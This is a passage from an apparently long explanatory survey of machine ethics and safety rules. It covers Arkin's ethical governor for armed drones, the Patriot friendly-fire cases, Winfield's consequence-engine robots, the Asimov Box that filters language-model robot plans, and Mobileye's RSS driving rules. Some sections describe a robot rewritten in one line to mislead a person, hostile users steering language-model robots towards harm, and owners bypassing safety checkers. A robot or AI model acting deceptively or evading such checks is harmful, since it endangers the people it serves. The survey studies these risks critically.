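1. The robot has identified the target with at least the certainty set for the mission.
2. The attack breaks none of the active prohibitions.
3. At least one active obligation requires the attack. It is not enough that the attack is permitted.
4. Some combination of weapon and release point keeps the expected collateral damage within a limit.

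If any test fails, the robot doesn't fire. When a rule blocks an attack, the governor also reports the rule to the planning software, so that the robot or its commander can try something else.

The limit in the fourth test depends on *military necessity*, the importance of destroying the target, which people rate from 1 to 5 before the mission.

| Military necessity | Highest level of collateral damage allowed |
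|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

Arkin and his colleagues made up these values for the demonstration. The table is a crude version of the legal principle of *proportionality*, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. It has no level above "high", so this test never blocks an attack on a target rated 5, however many civilians the attack would kill.

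### The cemetery and the convoy

The team tested the prototype in simulation and described two of the scenarios in detail. In both, a drone patrolled an area with two kill zones, and the software beneath the governor proposed attacking every enemy it identified. The targets had a military necessity of 2.

In the first scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The robot had identified them with enough certainty, but the map listed the cemetery as a cultural landmark. The attack therefore failed the second test, and the governor blocked it.

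It did so because of the place, not the funeral. None of the assertions the team listed mentioned mourners. If the soldiers had held the same funeral in an unmarked field, the landmark rule would not have applied, and any civilians present would have depended on the collateral damage estimate for protection.

In the second scenario, the drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition ruled out the attack itself, and the mission's orders required the drone to engage enemy convoys. The governor searched for a point from which to release a 500-pound bomb. It rejected points where the blast would damage the hospital or the apartment building, and chose one that spared both. The people in the taxi might still die, but the table allowed low collateral damage at this level of necessity, so the governor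 approved the attack.

The governor's rules allowed the possible death because, like the laws of war, they permitted some unintended harm to civilians. But the search had a weakness that the demonstration did not show. The algorithm tried the most effective weapon first and moved to a weaker one only if it found no acceptable release point. It therefore minimised casualties for the bomb without checking whether another weapon would cause fewer.

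The drone also carried four Hellfire missiles. In the team's hypothetical figures, the bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and could harm noncombatants up to 2,000 feet away. Each Hellfire had a 20 per cent chance and could harm noncombatants up to 20 feet away. If the missiles' chances were independent, firing all four would have had a 59 per cent chance of destroying the convoy (1 − 0.8⁴) and might well have spared the taxi. The laws of war require attackers to take feasible precautions when choosing weapons. Whether 59 per cent is good enough is a matter of judgement, but the algorithm stopped before that judgement could be made.

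### Telling soldiers from civilians

In the simulation, the robot always identified enemies correctly. Arkin and his colleagues called accurate target discrimination "a major assumption" of their research and believed engineers would eventually achieve it. The governor guaranteed that the robot would not make a forbidden attack, provided that the labels, maps, weapon data and rules were correct.

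Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield who campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons, thought this assumption left out the main problem. *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (Sharkey, 2012) called the governor a "back-end system" that relied entirely on information from other systems that nobody had built. Cameras and infrared sensors might detect a person, but not that the person is surrendering. Programmers also lack a definition of "civilian" to put into code, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Sharkey also said that the governor had no inference engine. The prototype did contain a simple one, but it could draw inferences only from the labels it received.

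A certainty threshold doesn't solve the problem, because even a very accurate classifier makes many mistakes where combatants are rare. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 people in a town are combatants, and a classifier is right 99 per cent of the time about both combatants and civilians. It labels 99 of the combatants correctly, but it also labels 49 of the 4,900 civilians as combatants, so about a third of the people it labels as combatants are civilians. If the stated certainty is 99 per cent in each case, all 148 people pass the governor's first test.

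Arkin did not dispute that discrimination was unsolved, but he narrowed his claim. Arkin (2015) recommended such robots only for specialised missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding the perimeter of Korea's demilitarised zone. He said they should fight alongside soldiers in wars between states, where they would meet fewer civilians than in a counterinsurgency. This restriction is sensible, because if 4,900 of the 5,000 people were combatants, the same classifier would wrongly mark only one civilian. But it excludes most of the wars the United States was fighting when Arkin proposed the governor, including the Iraq war, from which he took his evidence about soldiers' conduct.

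### Judging whether an attack is worth it

Sharkey divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing a weapon and an aiming point to reduce collateral damage, and the US military already had software for it, called bugsplat. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. Sharkey imagined a strike near a school with 200 children, where good software might reduce the deaths to 50 but would not show that the strike was justified.

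The prototype fits this description closely. It searched for release points by itself, but people had already decided how important the target was and how much damage that importance would justify. This arguably leaves the hard decision to commanders, but they make it before the mission, and a convoy that was worth attacking in the morning may be retreating by the afternoon.

William Fleischman, a computer scientist at Villanova University, argued in *Just say "no!" to lethal autonomous robotic weapons* (2015) that combat changes too quickly for a formal system to describe every morally relevant aspect of it. Arkin had already answered this objection in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013). He argued that a robot would only need to follow the law better than soldiers do in the particular situations it was designed for, which would not require the full moral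 faculties of a person.

### Perfection or the human record

Arkin gave the same answer to the broadest legal objection. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) concluded that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with the rules of distinction (between combatants and civilians), proportionality and military necessity, even with mechanisms like his. Arkin thought a ban premature. He wrote in 2015 that human conduct in war sets an "unfortunate low bar". He also pointed out that Human Rights Watch had urged armies to use precision-guided weapons in cities because they spare civilians, and argued that robots that outperformed soldiers would deserve the same support.

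Comparing robots with soldiers is fair in principle, because a weapon that kills fewer civilians than soldiers would is an improvement, even if it sometimes kills them unlawfully. But Arkin had no measurements of how robots would perform, and his evidence about soldiers mainly concerned attitudes and deliberate mistreatment. Armies also kill civilians by mistake, or as collateral damage that they consider lawful. A robot without anger might commit no massacres but still misidentify more people than a soldier would.

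Arkin and Fleischman drew opposite lessons from the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf in 1988, which killed all 290 people on board. Arkin partly blamed "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress ignore information that doesn't fit what they expect, and argued that robots need not share this weakness. Fleischman pointed to the ship's software, which had given the airliner a tracking label recently used for a friendly fighter coming in to land. This allowed the crew to misread the airliner as descending to attack. On that account, a calmer decision-maker with the same data might have made the same mistake.

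### Who controls the governor

The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2011) argued in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* that comparing an ethical governor to a steam engine's governor hides a conflict of interest. The owner of a steam engine wants the governor to work, because an engine that runs too fast may destroy itself. But an army that is losing a battle may want its robots to fire when their governors would prevent it. The army also writes the governors' rules and can change them.

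Arkin's design let people overrule the governor. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009), Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argued that only a human should be able to do so, and only to prevent an imminent catastrophe. The robot would warn the operator, who would have to explicitly accept responsibility. Before each mission, the operator would also have to read every obligation to use force and tick a box beside it. The robot could not change its rules during a mission. This restriction was partly a reply to Matthias's earlier argument that people can't fairly be held responsible for a learning machine whose behaviour they can't predict.

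These measures would make it easier to find out afterwards who allowed an unlawful attack, but they would not prevent one if the operator and the commander both wanted it. The guarantee therefore depends on the robot's sensors and on the good faith of the army that owns it.

### The word "ethical"

Several critics thought the name "ethical governor" was itself a hazard. Sharkey compared the governor to a thermostat. In the example, the owner of a care home saves money by letting elderly residents freeze, so a court makes the owner install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. Nobody would call the thermostat ethical, even though the court's decision is.

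Arkin had also proposed a component that modelled guilt as a number. The number rose whenever people reported that the robot had broken a rule, and the robot stopped using its weapons once the number passed a threshold. Sharkey suggested that "weapons disabler" would describe it better. He worried that words like "guilt" and "humane" would persuade politicians and generals that a technical solution was close. A 2012 US Defense Science Board report, which he quotes, similarly warned that treating unmanned systems as if they could reason about morality distracts from writing good rules of engagement for the people who use them.

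Fleischman was harsher, calling research on the governor an "ethical smoke-screen" that made autonomous weapons look legitimate. Arkin had already listed a similar argument against his own project in *Ethical Robots in Warfare* (2009), that the military might use such research to justify other political aims. He answered the wider criticism by arguing that armies will use any valuable robotics research whether or not its authors take military money, so researchers should help restrain its use.

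Arkin accepted that robots have no moral agency and that a human must always bear responsibility for their use. He called the governor "ethical" in the sense that it applied rules people had already agreed on. But some of those rules were simply orders, such as the obligation to attack enemy convoys, which is not an ethical principle. "Rules-of-engagement filter" would have been a more accurate name. Matthias criticized the design for conflating moral rules with laws and rules of engagement.

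### The Patriot losses of 2003

Arkin counted the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, among existing autonomous weapons. It had no ethical governor, but its software classified targets by rules, and its crews had rules of engagement for each class. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The system sent the aircraft a coded IFF (identification friend or foe) query and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, killing both airmen instantly.

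Ivor Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Royal Air Force's inquiry had found no single cause. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed. The Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too wide, because programmers had based them on the many types in use around the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have, and a Tornado descending to land fit them. The rules of engagement were also too weak to protect a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified. FlightGlobal reported that the battery's crew was newly trained and was operating without the usual links to other units because vital parts of its communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf.

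The second aircraft was an American Navy fighter returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* (The Register, 2004). Its pilot, Nathan White, was killed. The AI Incident Database, which reprints The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), records that the system misclassified this aircraft too and that someone approved the shot.

The Tornado case is a perception gap of the kind Sharkey feared, made worse by a specification that was too broad. Everyone followed the rules, which were applied as written to anything labelled an anti-radiation missile. A governor like Arkin's would probably have approved the shot, because the laws of war don't forbid shooting down an incoming missile and the crew's orders covered it. The battery also couldn't have held its fire as readily as Arkin's robots, which need not protect themselves, because there were people beside the radar.

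Narrowing the criteria, as the inquiry recommended, would have reduced the risk but made the system more likely to miss a real missile. Having people in charge of the Patriot did not remove the risk either, because the crew had little information besides the computer's label and the lack of an IFF reply, and both pointed to an enemy missile.

### Human control in law and policy

No public record shows an armed force fielding Arkin's governor. Arkin wrote in 2013 that the prototype was far from a fieldable solution and that he had tested it only in simulation. Its guarantee has therefore never been tested in use. Later researchers built ethical action selection into small laboratory robots rather than weapons.

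The governor had more influence as an argument. In April 2013 a coalition launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and the following month Christof Heyns, the United Nations' expert on extrajudicial killings, called for national moratoria on autonomous weapons. Arkin supported a moratorium instead of a ban, until researchers could establish whether they would save civilians. That November, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, 117 states agreed to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Arkin debated Sharkey at the first meeting, in Geneva in May 2014.

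Early diplomatic talks focused on a different safeguard, keeping some form of human control, according to the UNSW Centre for Ideas' *Ron Arkin and his robots*. Human Rights Watch and its allies, by then a campaign of 270 organisations, wanted a treaty to prohibit weapons that operate without "meaningful human control" or that target people. In 2023 the convention's members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement by 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a result.

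American policy also relies more on human judgement and testing than on built-in rules. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, allowed some classes of autonomous weapon only if senior officials approved them, though Arkin saw it as close to a moratorium. The version reissued in January 2023 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Developers must verify the hardware and software, test the weapon under realistic conditions, and test it again after significant changes. Most new kinds of autonomous weapon also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

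This kind of assurance can account for bad sensors and confused operators, which the governor's rules could not, but it provides no guarantee. The directive also exempts some systems from the senior review, including human-supervised weapons that defend a manned base against sudden attacks, a category that appears to cover Patriot batteries.

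## 2014–2026: Robots that predict the consequences of their actions

Arkin's governor could stop a robot from firing but could not make it help anyone. To obey the "inaction" half of Asimov's First Law, a robot has to predict what will happen to a person if it does nothing. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, thought until 2014 that nobody could build a robot that chose its actions by ethical rules. He recalls in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025) that he changed his mind when he realised the technology already existed. Engineers routinely use simulators to test a robot's software before running it on the real machine. A robot that ran such a simulator continuously could test each action before taking it.

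In *Robots with Internal Models* (2014), Winfield argued that safe and ethical autonomous robots might be impossible without internal models. Part of the attraction, as Vanderelst and Winfield explained in *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), was that designers would not need to list every hazard, because the robot would work out the dangers of each situation as it arose. But a simulator predicts only the kinds of danger that its model includes, so designers still have to include holes, for example, even though they don't have to foresee every way of falling into one.

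### The consequence engine

In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu called the simulator and the software around it a *consequence engine*. It repeated four steps every half second:

1. Read the current position and heading of the robot and of any person nearby.
2. For each action the robot could take next, simulate the following ten seconds, including the person's movements.
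3. Score the outcome separately for the robot and the person, for example 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into a hole.
4. Apply a rule to the scores, and pass the result to the robot's ordinary controller.

The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so half a second was enough to test about 30 actions.

The rule is short. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses among the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action with the least bad outcome for the person, even if that puts the robot at risk. Winfield and colleagues illustrated it with a person walking towards a hole:

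| Robot's action | Score for robot | Score for person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |

The person's scores differ, so the rule selects "ahead right", and the robot deliberately causes a collision that an ordinary safety system would forbid. If the person were going to fall in no matter what the robot did, all their scores would be 10, and the robot would protect itself.

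Winfield and colleagues did not claim that such a robot was ethical in a sense ethicists would accept. In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues quoted a moral philosopher who granted only that the robot could attend to "one kind of moral consideration", the consequences of an action.

### One person in danger, then two

The team tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena about two metres across. A second e-puck stood in for the person. The hole was a virtual 60-centimetre square whose position the team gave to the first robot. Cameras around the arena tracked both robots, and a laptop ran the simulation. The engine assumed that the second e-puck would keep its speed and direction.

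This set-up removed most of the perception gap. Outside a laboratory, a robot would have to recognise for itself that a person was at risk. Winfield, Michael and colleagues describe this as difficult even in controlled surroundings. The robot would also have to judge how serious the risk was, since a fall is more dangerous for a frail person than for a fit one.

In the first trial, the robot was alone and had to get past the hole to reach a goal, which it did every time. In the second trial, the other e-puck drove straight at the hole, which it could not detect. The robot left its course, headed off the other e-puck and then continued to its goal. This worked in every run, though the paper does not give the number of runs. The rescue relied on the other e-puck's own obstacle avoidance, which made it turn aside when the robot came close, so it might not work for a person who is looking at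 a phone.

Winfield and colleagues then sent two proxy humans towards the hole at once, from equal distances. Winfield (2014) reported 33 runs in a blog post. The robot saved one of the two in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14.

The robot had time to save at least one e-puck, but videos of the failures showed it setting off towards one, turning towards the other, and reaching neither in time. Winfield called this dithering. The engine started afresh every half second with no record of its previous choice, so a small change could reverse the decision when the two dangers were almost equal. Most of the successes were luck. No two runs started in exactly the same way, and sometimes the robot was well on its way to one e-puck before the engine detected the danger to the other.

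Starting afresh had helped in the second trial, because real e-pucks do not travel in perfectly straight lines and frequent recalculation corrected the resulting errors. But each simulation in effect assumed that the robot would stick with the action being tested, when it might abandon that action half a second later. This was a gap in the engine's model of the robot itself.

The robot had no rule for choosing between the two. Winfield and colleagues left one out deliberately, because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write it, and because they wanted to see what the robot would do in a balanced dilemma. That is a good reason not to rank one person above another. But a rule to finish one rescue before starting the next would not have required ranking anyone, and would probably have prevented most of the 14 failures. A reader of the blog pointed out that Asimov had already thought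 of this. In his novel *The Robots of Dawn*, robots break exact ties at random and then stick to their choice.

### What the model checker proved

A few dozen runs could not establish that the engine would always choose correctly. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher of the University of Liverpool, with Winfield, used a model checker to try to prove that it would. NASA's researchers had used the same kind of tool on Remote Agent. This model checker explored every possible execution of the program itself, not of a simplified model.

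To use it, they had to rewrite the engine. The e-puck's software gave each action a single score, a weighted sum that included the distance to the goal and the danger to each party, and chose the action with the highest score instead of applying the short rule literally. The new version kept only the actions least harmful to humans, then narrowed these to the ones least harmful to the robot, and finally chose the one that ended nearest the goal. The proofs are about this version, so they do not cover the code that ran in the trials.

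Dennis and colleagues first put the new engine in a simulated grid of 25 squares with a hole in the centre. The robot could move to any square in one step, while each of two humans had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole. The checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. In some runs humans fell into the hole, so the checker could not prove that they never did. It did prove that a human never falls in if the robot's data show that the human is in danger and that there is a safe path to that human.

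A second tool calculated how often the humans fell. The first human never fell, but the second fell with a probability of 0.71875. The robot always began by moving to a far corner, the closest it could safely get to its goal, and this put the hole between it and the second human. It then had no safe path, so the guarantee did not apply. The engine looked only one action ahead, so it could not account for moves that would make a later rescue impossible.

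Dennis and colleagues warned that the grid was much cruder than the original experiment, so the 72 per cent figure is weak evidence about real robots. The guarantee was true, but it covered the wrong property. It required the robot to help only when it could, and the robot's first move had left it unable to help.

They also checked the engine without any particular surroundings. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four predicted outcomes. The human could fall into the hole, the robot could fall into the hole, the human could have a collision, or the robot could have a collision. The checker covered all 65,536 possibilities (16 combinations for each action, so 16⁴ for all four). The engine chose an action that was predicted to let the human fall only if the same was predicted for every other action. It chose one that was predicted to let the robot fall only if,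 under every other action, the human or the robot was predicted to fall or the human was predicted to have a collision.

These theorems are about the simulator's predictions, so if it wrongly predicts that a person will stop at the edge, the engine may let them fall without violating either theorem. Dennis and colleagues acknowledged that the simulator limits the whole system, and they took the order of priorities as given. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a later check of the same kind, in which a version of Asimov's laws supplied the priorities.

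Other proofs in this line of work needed only mild assumptions about the world. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues showed that their robot's method of comparing outcomes could not rank them in a cycle. They assumed, for instance, that if one position is closer to a danger than a second, and the second is closer than a third, then the first is closer than the third. Nobody is likely to dispute that, but the simulator's predictions of where people will end up are much easier to doubt.

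*WAtcher* (2026) gives some idea of how accurate such predictions can be for robots that handle objects. It tests a learned detector that uses camera views and about one second of proposed movement to predict whether the movement will cause a hazard. The detector caught 94 of 100 hazards and raised false alarms on 10 of 200 safe movements. Adding a prediction of what the proposed movement would lead to, which is Winfield's basic idea, raised the average of the success rates on hazardous and safe movements by 4.8 percentage points compared with using the current views alone. A robot that applied a perfectly verified rule to this detector's predictions would still miss 6 hazards in 100.

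### Changing one line

Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield moved the approach to NAO robots, 60-centimetre-tall humanoids. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) showed how easily a helpful robot can be made to act against the person it is helping.

The experiment was a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two marked positions on the floor served as buttons, one correct and one wrong. One NAO played a human who did not know which button was correct, and the other was an assistant that knew. About once a second, the assistant predicted the results of five possible actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, and pointing to either button. For each result it calculated one value for the human and one for itself, and both values rose with distance from the wrong button. A single line of code determined which value the assistant tried to maximise.

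| Value maximised | What the assistant did |
|---|---|
| The human's | Pointed to the correct button if the human was heading for the wrong one |
| Its own | Walked to the correct button itself, sometimes blocking the human |
| The human's, with the sign reversed | Pointed to the wrong button if the human was heading for the correct one |

Vanderelst and Winfield argued that this follows from the abilities a robot needs to protect people. It must predict what they will do and represent what they want, and anyone who controls the robot can use the same abilities to exploit or hurt them. In 2016 they still favoured ethical robots, provided that laws governed the robots' use. In the published version, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), they concluded that the risks raised serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all. A manufacturer might secretly program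 a robot to exploit its customers, a user or technician might choose harmful settings, or hackers might turn a fleet of driverless cars into weapons. In their earlier paper on the architecture, they had counted it as an advantage that different users could have different ethical settings. Winfield wrote in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018) that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

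The experiment is weaker evidence against the design than this conclusion suggests. It shows that the change is easy for someone who can already edit the code, but that person could also make an ordinary robot steer into people by reversing its obstacle avoidance. Vanderelst and Winfield accepted that hackers can also attack robots without explicit ethics, but argued that ethical robots are uniquely vulnerable because a small number of rules controls their behaviour. But having few rules also helps defenders. Dennis and colleagues could check every case because the rule was so short, and a manufacturer could store a short rule in memory that nobody can rewrite remotely.

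The argument is stronger against robots that intervene than against governors that only block. A reversed blocking governor will let through any harmful action that the rest of the software proposes, but it will not generate new ones. The NAO's ethical software generated its own options, and in its model the human always followed its advice. Reversing it made the robot deceptive, which it could not have been without that software. This risk comes with the "inaction" half of the First Law, because the ability to steer people away from danger can also be used to harm them.

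The proposed defences also have problems. In the 2016 version, a robot would confirm its rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed. In the 2018 version, it would instead keep running without the rules, so an attacker might be able to disable its ethical rules just by blocking the connection. Vanderelst and Winfield did not expect encryption or such checks to stop a determined hacker.

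So far, there have been few ethical robots to hack. Winfield, Michael and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations, all in laboratories, and in 2025 Winfield wrote that there were still no ethical robots in the real world.

### The Asimov Box

In a project at Princeton University, Alex Glaser, Alexandra Bodrova and Tom Silver assume that a robot's user may be hostile. They presented it in April 2026 in *Concept and Prototype of an “Asimov Box” for Safeguarding Robots*. They are concerned with robots that take orders through a language model, which tries to be helpful even if the order is harmful.

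The design has two sides. On the "black" side, the language model reads the user's prompt and writes a sequence of commands. These travel over a one-way link to the "red" side, which checks them against rules, changes them if necessary, and passes them to the robot's motors. The red side never sees the prompt, so a cover story cannot change how it applies the rules. But it also lacks information about what the user wants. For example, carrying a can of petrol into a garage takes the same movements whether the user plans to fill a lawnmower or start a fire.

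When a plan's safety is uncertain, the checker can order a physical test. In the team's example, a user asks the robot to put a metal cube in a shipping container, and the cube could be aluminium or uranium. The robot, a four-legged Spot made by Boston Dynamics, can use a scale and a Geiger counter. A ten-centimetre cube of aluminium weighs 2.7 kilograms and one of uranium about 19, so weighing the cube would identify the metal. The checker runs a test only if the chance that the result will change its decision makes the test worthwhile. It silently drops any plan that is unsafe or that it cannot verify.

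Testing the cube directly addresses the perception gap. Arkin's governor had to rely on whatever label the sensors supplied, while this checker can gather more evidence. But it does so only when a statistical measure indicates uncertainty. A method called conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers that includes the true one with a chosen probability, 90 per cent in the team's illustration. If the set contains several answers, the checker needs more information. At that setting, about one set in ten may omit the true answer, and if the set contains only "aluminium", the checker won't weigh the cube, even if that answer is wrong. The 90 per cent also depends on new cases resembling those used to calibrate the method, and a hostile user can choose cases that don't.

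Glaser and colleagues took the two-sided design from an instrument for nuclear inspections, in which the host country and the inspectors each supply part of the equipment. In an inspection, each party can watch for tampering by the other, but a robot's owner may be alone with the box and could try to rewire the motors to bypass it. The language model can still write a harmful plan with the box installed, so the box does not answer the question Princeton's Keller Center, which chose the project for funding, uses to introduce it, which is whether robots could "forget" how to do harm.

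A similar checker, SafeGate, has progressed further. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) reports that SafeGate accepted significantly fewer harmful tasks than the methods it was compared with, while still accepting most safe ones, but the paper describes the tests on real robots only qualitatively. Glaser and colleagues demonstrated the Asimov Box with Spot but gave no success rates, and they do not appear to have published any since.

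## 2017–2026: Formal safety rules for automated driving

Unlike ethical robots, which have stayed in laboratories, automated cars now drive in ordinary traffic. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that would let developers prove such a car safe. The paper came from Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems that Intel had just bought.

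"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" (2017) argued for a proof of safety because test driving could never provide enough evidence. It put the death rate for human drivers at about one per million hours and predicted that society would demand a rate a thousand times lower from machines. Testing for that rate would take roughly 30 billion miles of driving, and would have to start again after any change to the planning software. The paper also described simulators as unreliable, because a new driving style might confuse human drivers in a way that the simulator left out.

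### A car that never causes a crash

RSS guarantees only that a car following its rules will never *cause* a crash. No car can guarantee that it will never be hit, because a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway cannot stop them from driving into it, and it could avoid such positions only by staying parked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues took this idea from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable precautions against harming others. Drivers cannot prepare for everything that others might do, so they assume that others will behave within reasonable limits, which RSS expresses as numbers.

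It formalises five rules:

1. Do not hit a car from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way when another driver fails to give it.
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
5. Avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another.

Under RSS, a situation becomes *dangerous* when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Each car must then make a "proper response", and a car that fails to do so is to blame for any crash that follows. When one car follows another, the rear car must, after a short response time, brake at a set rate or harder until the distance is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than a set maximum. If a car drifts in from the next lane, it must stop moving sideways. If it keeps coming, the other car must take evasive action if it can do so without breaking its obligations to anyone else.

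The proof for one car following another works by induction. The rear car sets off at a safe distance, and a crash can happen only after the situation has become dangerous. In each dangerous situation, the proper response keeps the cars apart until the distance is safe again or the rear car has stopped, and the same reasoning applies to the next one. If every car on the road complied, there would be no collisions. A car can also handle each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit on its acceleration, because RSS never requires it to speed up for the car behind while braking for the car in front.

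Other researchers have since checked parts of this reasoning. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that cars obeying the lengthwise rules do not collide. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that Mobileye wrote the rules as equations of motion, from which nobody could derive logical consequences. It restates them in deontic logic, which Bringsjord had used for hospital robots.

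### The safe following distance

The first rule depends on a formula for the smallest safe gap, *d*, between two cars travelling in the same direction:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here *v* is the rear car's speed and *u* is the front car's. The rear car may accelerate at up to *a* during its response time ρ, and must then brake at *b* or harder. The front car is assumed to brake no harder than *B*. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

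For example, two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds and acceleration of 2 m/s². The rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s².

| Term | Meaning | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| vρ | Distance the rear car covers at its original speed before braking | 10.0 |
| ½aρ² | Extra distance if it is accelerating at the time | 0.25 |
| (v + aρ)² / 2b | Distance it needs to stop from its new speed of 21 m/s | 55.1 |
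| −u² / 2B | Distance the front car covers while stopping | −25.0 |
| d | Safe distance | 40.4 |

Suppose the rear car reaches a patch of ice and can brake at only 3 m/s². It now needs a gap of 58.8 metres, so the prescribed distance is about 18 metres too short. It hits the stationary front car at 10.5 m/s, or 38 km/h. If the ice had limited both cars to 3 m/s², a gap of 17 metres would have been enough, because the front car would also have taken longer to stop. The danger comes from the difference in grip between the two cars, which is hard to measure from either car.

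Strictly speaking, this crash does not refute the guarantee, because the rear car did not brake at 4 m/s² as RSS required. Under RSS, the rear car would be at fault, even though it had no way to comply.

### Brakes, slopes and ice

The most detailed critique came from a project funded by Intel, where one of its authors, Jack Weast, worked. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) confirmed the formula for ordinary cases but found that it missed some collisions. The formula compares only the two cars' stopping positions, so it can miss a crash that happens before both have stopped.

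If the braking rates in the example are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4, the formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car would come to rest well behind the front car. But the front car starts to slow half a second earlier, and the rear car will hit it unless the gap is at least 1.9 metres. The theorem was not false, because the original proof assumed that the rear car's promised braking was weaker than the front car's. An engineer who used the formula where that assumption did not hold would still get an unsafe distance, and Koopman and colleagues supplied an extra equation for such cases.

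Their larger worry was that nobody knows the true values to put into the formula. Slopes, bends, worn tyres, hot brakes and puddles reduce a car's braking. The car in front may have better brakes than expected, or may stop abruptly because a boulder has fallen on it. In snow, the front car's tyres may be on a cleared track while the rear car's are slightly to one side, on ice. Sensors also make errors, and may give several bad readings in a row.

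Koopman and colleagues calculated safe following distances for two cars at 25 m/s with various braking abilities. When both cars could brake well, the distance was about 40 metres. When the rear car was on ice and the front car had exceptional grip, it was 727 metres. A single setting for all conditions would therefore be unsafe on ice or intolerable on a dry summer road.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, acknowledging that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than the assumed maximum. Raising the maximum makes such failures rarer, but if it were raised far enough, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as a stationary obstacle, and traffic could not flow. They wanted regulators to choose the values, and allowed different ones for wet roads, ice and snow. This works well for assigning blame when a driver exceeds an agreed limit, but it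 doesn't help a car detect that the next ten metres of road are icy.

Koopman and colleagues suggested dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as "flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 mph" or "steep hill with ice". Engineers would prove the car safe within each region, and separate software would estimate which region the car was in. If a ball rolled into the street, the software would switch to a region that assumed a child was about to follow, and the car would slow to a crawl. This keeps the proofs intact and confines the uncertainty to the choice of region, so the car's safety depends on how likely the software is to choose correctly.

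Mobileye's proof covers planning, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made a separate statistical argument for sensing. They proposed using at least two independent systems to detect each object, which they thought developers could validate with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. That figure would be too low if fog or glare tended to blind both systems at once. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue more generally that it is hard to build a governor for a car without relying on machine learning to perceive the traffic. Runtime filters for learned controllers face the same difficulty.

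Mobileye meanwhile extended the rules to cars with human drivers. *Vision Zero* (2019) describes a preventive braking system based on RSS, with guarantees that hold when everyone on the road complies. Koopman and colleagues had urged more work with governments and standards bodies. In 2022 the IEEE, an engineering association, published IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions behind such safety models. It lists the kinds of assumption about other road users that a model must include, such as how hard they might brake, but does not set their values. The standard is useful because it requires engineers to state their assumptions, but two cars that meet it can keep very different distances.

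### The Cruise accident of October 2023

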